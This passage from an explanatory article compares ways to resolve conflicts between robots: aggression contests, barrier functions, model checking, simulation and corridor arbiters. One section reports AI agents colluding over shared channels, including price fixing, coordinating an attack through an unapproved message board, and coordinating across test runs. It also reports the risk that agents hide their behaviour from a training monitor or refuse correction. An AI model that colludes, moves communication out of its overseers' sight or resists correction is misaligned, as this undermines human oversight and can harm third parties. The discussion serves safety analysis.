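|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, first computer | 28.0 | 87.3 | 79.5 | – |
| Longer corridors, first computer | 25.1 | 65.5 | 112.9 | – |
| Office, second computer | – | 65.5 | 63.6 | 75.3 |
| Longer corridors, second computer | – | 64.2 | about 90 | about 90 |

If the robots had never got in each other's way, they could have made 126 trips in the office and 132 in the building with longer corridors.

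Any contest roughly tripled the number of trips in the office, but the comparison makes contests look better than they are. Robots without a contest "panicked" whenever they met, wandering off in a random direction for a while. Panic, which Zuluaga included to stop robots from blocking each other forever, wasted a great deal of time. A simple right-of-way rule might have done much better, but Zuluaga didn't test one.

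Basing aggression on the time since the last goal did slightly worse in the office than random aggression, which is the fairer baseline, probably because the narrow corridor was halfway between the goals. Robots meeting there had similar levels of aggression and took longer to settle the contest. Basing aggression on the time spent in the narrow part gave 15% more trips than random aggression in the office and about 40% more in the longer corridors. It also led the robots to form queues going in the same direction, which nobody had designed, so they met head-on less often.

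Zuluaga also tested the contest on two real robots, which circled an O-shaped track in opposite directions and held about 30 contests in 20 minutes. According to the thesis, the later version was effective there too, but we can't tell from two robots on a small track how it would work in a crowded warehouse.

The method handles queues poorly. A single robot deep in a corridor can force a whole line of robots to reverse, because no robot in the line can detect whether others are behind it. The contest also depends on every robot following the rules. Zuluaga's robots all ran the same program, but a robot that never backed away would win every time.

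### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula that limits a robot's movement so that it stays out of danger. The designer chooses a quantity $h$ that is positive as long as the robots are safe, such as the gap between them minus a minimum of 20 cm. The robots must then move so that

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The robots may close in quickly while they are far apart, but must slow down as $h$ approaches zero. The software usually changes the tree's command as little as it can to meet this condition. Ögren and Sprague discuss barrier functions as a way to add safety guarantees to behaviour trees.

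The parcel robots act once a second, so the condition becomes $h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $h$ can fall by at most half each second. When the robots are 50 cm apart, $h$ is 30 cm, so the gap may shrink by at most 15 cm, and each robot drives 7.5 cm instead of the usual 10. The gap then goes from 50 cm to 35, 27.5 and 23.75, and never reaches 20. The push rule applies only within 10 cm and the gripper reaches no further, so the shoving and the tug-of-war become impossible.

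But the robots now stand 20 cm apart in the corridor and neither can pass. The inequality prevents collisions without helping to deliver the parcel. On an open floor the robots could satisfy it by steering around each other, but in a corridor they also need a right-of-way rule.

The calculation also assumes that each robot does half the slowing down. If only A follows the rule and B keeps coming at 10 cm per tick, A has to reverse at the same speed once they are 20 cm apart. When A reaches the end wall, no command satisfies the inequality.

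### Checking every state or simulating many robots

A model checker can search the combined states of several robots, but the number of states multiplies with each robot added. Suppose a parcel robot can be in 50 places, with its tray full or empty and with ten levels of push force. That makes 1,000 states for one robot, a million for two and $10^{30}$ for ten. If the robots are identical, the checker only needs to count how many are in each state, which cuts the total for ten to about $3 \times 10^{23}$. Modern checkers can also process large sets of states together without listing each state. Serbinowska and colleagues use an efficient encoding to speed up the search, but no encoding removes the problem for every swarm.

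Checking two robots would be enough to find the parcel robots' faults, but not the deadlock at the crossroads, which takes four robots. A designer who can check only three will therefore find no deadlock, which is correct for three robots but wrong for the building.

Even with unlimited computing power, somebody has to write down what the swarm should do. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

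Simulation can handle far more robots because it follows one run at a time, but it can miss rare events. If a fault occurs in one run out of a thousand, a test of a hundred runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Results can also depend on the computer running the simulation. In the table of trips above, the robots with random aggression made 87.3 trips in the office on one computer and 65.5 on another. Zuluaga attributes this to differences in timing between the two machines. A designer who tested one method on the first computer and another on the second could easily have picked the worse method.

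### A shared channel or an arbiter

Robots that can communicate may avoid meeting at all. An arbiter, which can be a very simple program, lets one robot into the corridor at a time while the others wait outside. Each of Ocado's warehouse robots similarly needs clearance before it moves. The arbiter can also detect what a robot in Zuluaga's corridor could not, such as a queue of five robots facing a single one.

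If the arbiter fails, traffic stops, and a robot that breaks down in the corridor may keep all the others out. With two arbiters, two robots can deadlock, each waiting forever for a corridor the other holds. A common fix is to make every robot claim corridors in the same order.

When agents choose their own strategies, it matters whether they only need reassurance or have a reason to break their word. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries' cyber-defence agents. If both wait for human approval, each gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. An agent should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, so a trustworthy message saying "I'm waiting" would be enough to make both wait. In the advertising example, a message wouldn't be enough, because agent 1 gains by launching even when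 it knows that agent 2 is asking.

A channel that helps agents avoid conflict can also help them collude. Anthropic's competing seller agents used their channel to fix prices, and OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack through an unapproved message board. Anderson reports another case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

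Anderson expects training to involve the same trade-off. Less deferential agents would be harder to draw into an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they might hold on to their own tasks so firmly that they fight over them or refuse correction. Using a language model to penalise bad behaviour during training may not solve this, since it also rewards agents for hiding what they do. If a model monitors the agents, Anderson recommends that it differ from the model they run on, ideally coming from another family, so that it is less likely to fail in the same situations.

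### The same corridor under each remedy

Model checking and simulation find faults without changing what the robots do. The other remedies are easier to compare using the example of the parcel robots' corridor. Suppose the robots no longer take parcels from each other's trays, and two of them meet going in opposite directions. In the last column, robot A follows the remedy but the other robot still runs the original tree, perhaps because it belongs to another company.

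| Remedy | One robot loaded, one empty | Both loaded | Other robot runs the original tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for other robots | Both wait forever | Both wait forever | It pushes A, harder each time |
| Limit the push to 8 N | Endless shoving | Endless shoving | It soon pushes harder than A can |
| Empty robot backs out | The parcel arrives | Both wait forever | It pushes A if A is loaded and waiting |
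| Contest of aggression | One backs up, one passes | One backs up, one passes | A always backs up |
| Barrier function | They stop 20 cm apart | They stop 20 cm apart | A reverses until it meets a wall |
| Arbiter for the corridor | They take turns | They take turns | It enters without asking |

Only the contest and the arbiter get both loaded robots through, and the contest works only if there is room to back up. If the other robot follows none of the rules, the barrier function and the contest at least keep A away from it as long as A has somewhere to go.

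A sensible design would probably combine several of these. An arbiter could direct normal traffic, a barrier function could deal with robots that don't follow its directions, and a force limit could reduce the damage if both failed. A monitor with a deadline could call a person when a parcel was late. But the designer has to check each added rule against the rest. For example, a barrier function that makes A reverse out of the corridor could back it into the robot that the arbiter has told to wait behind it.
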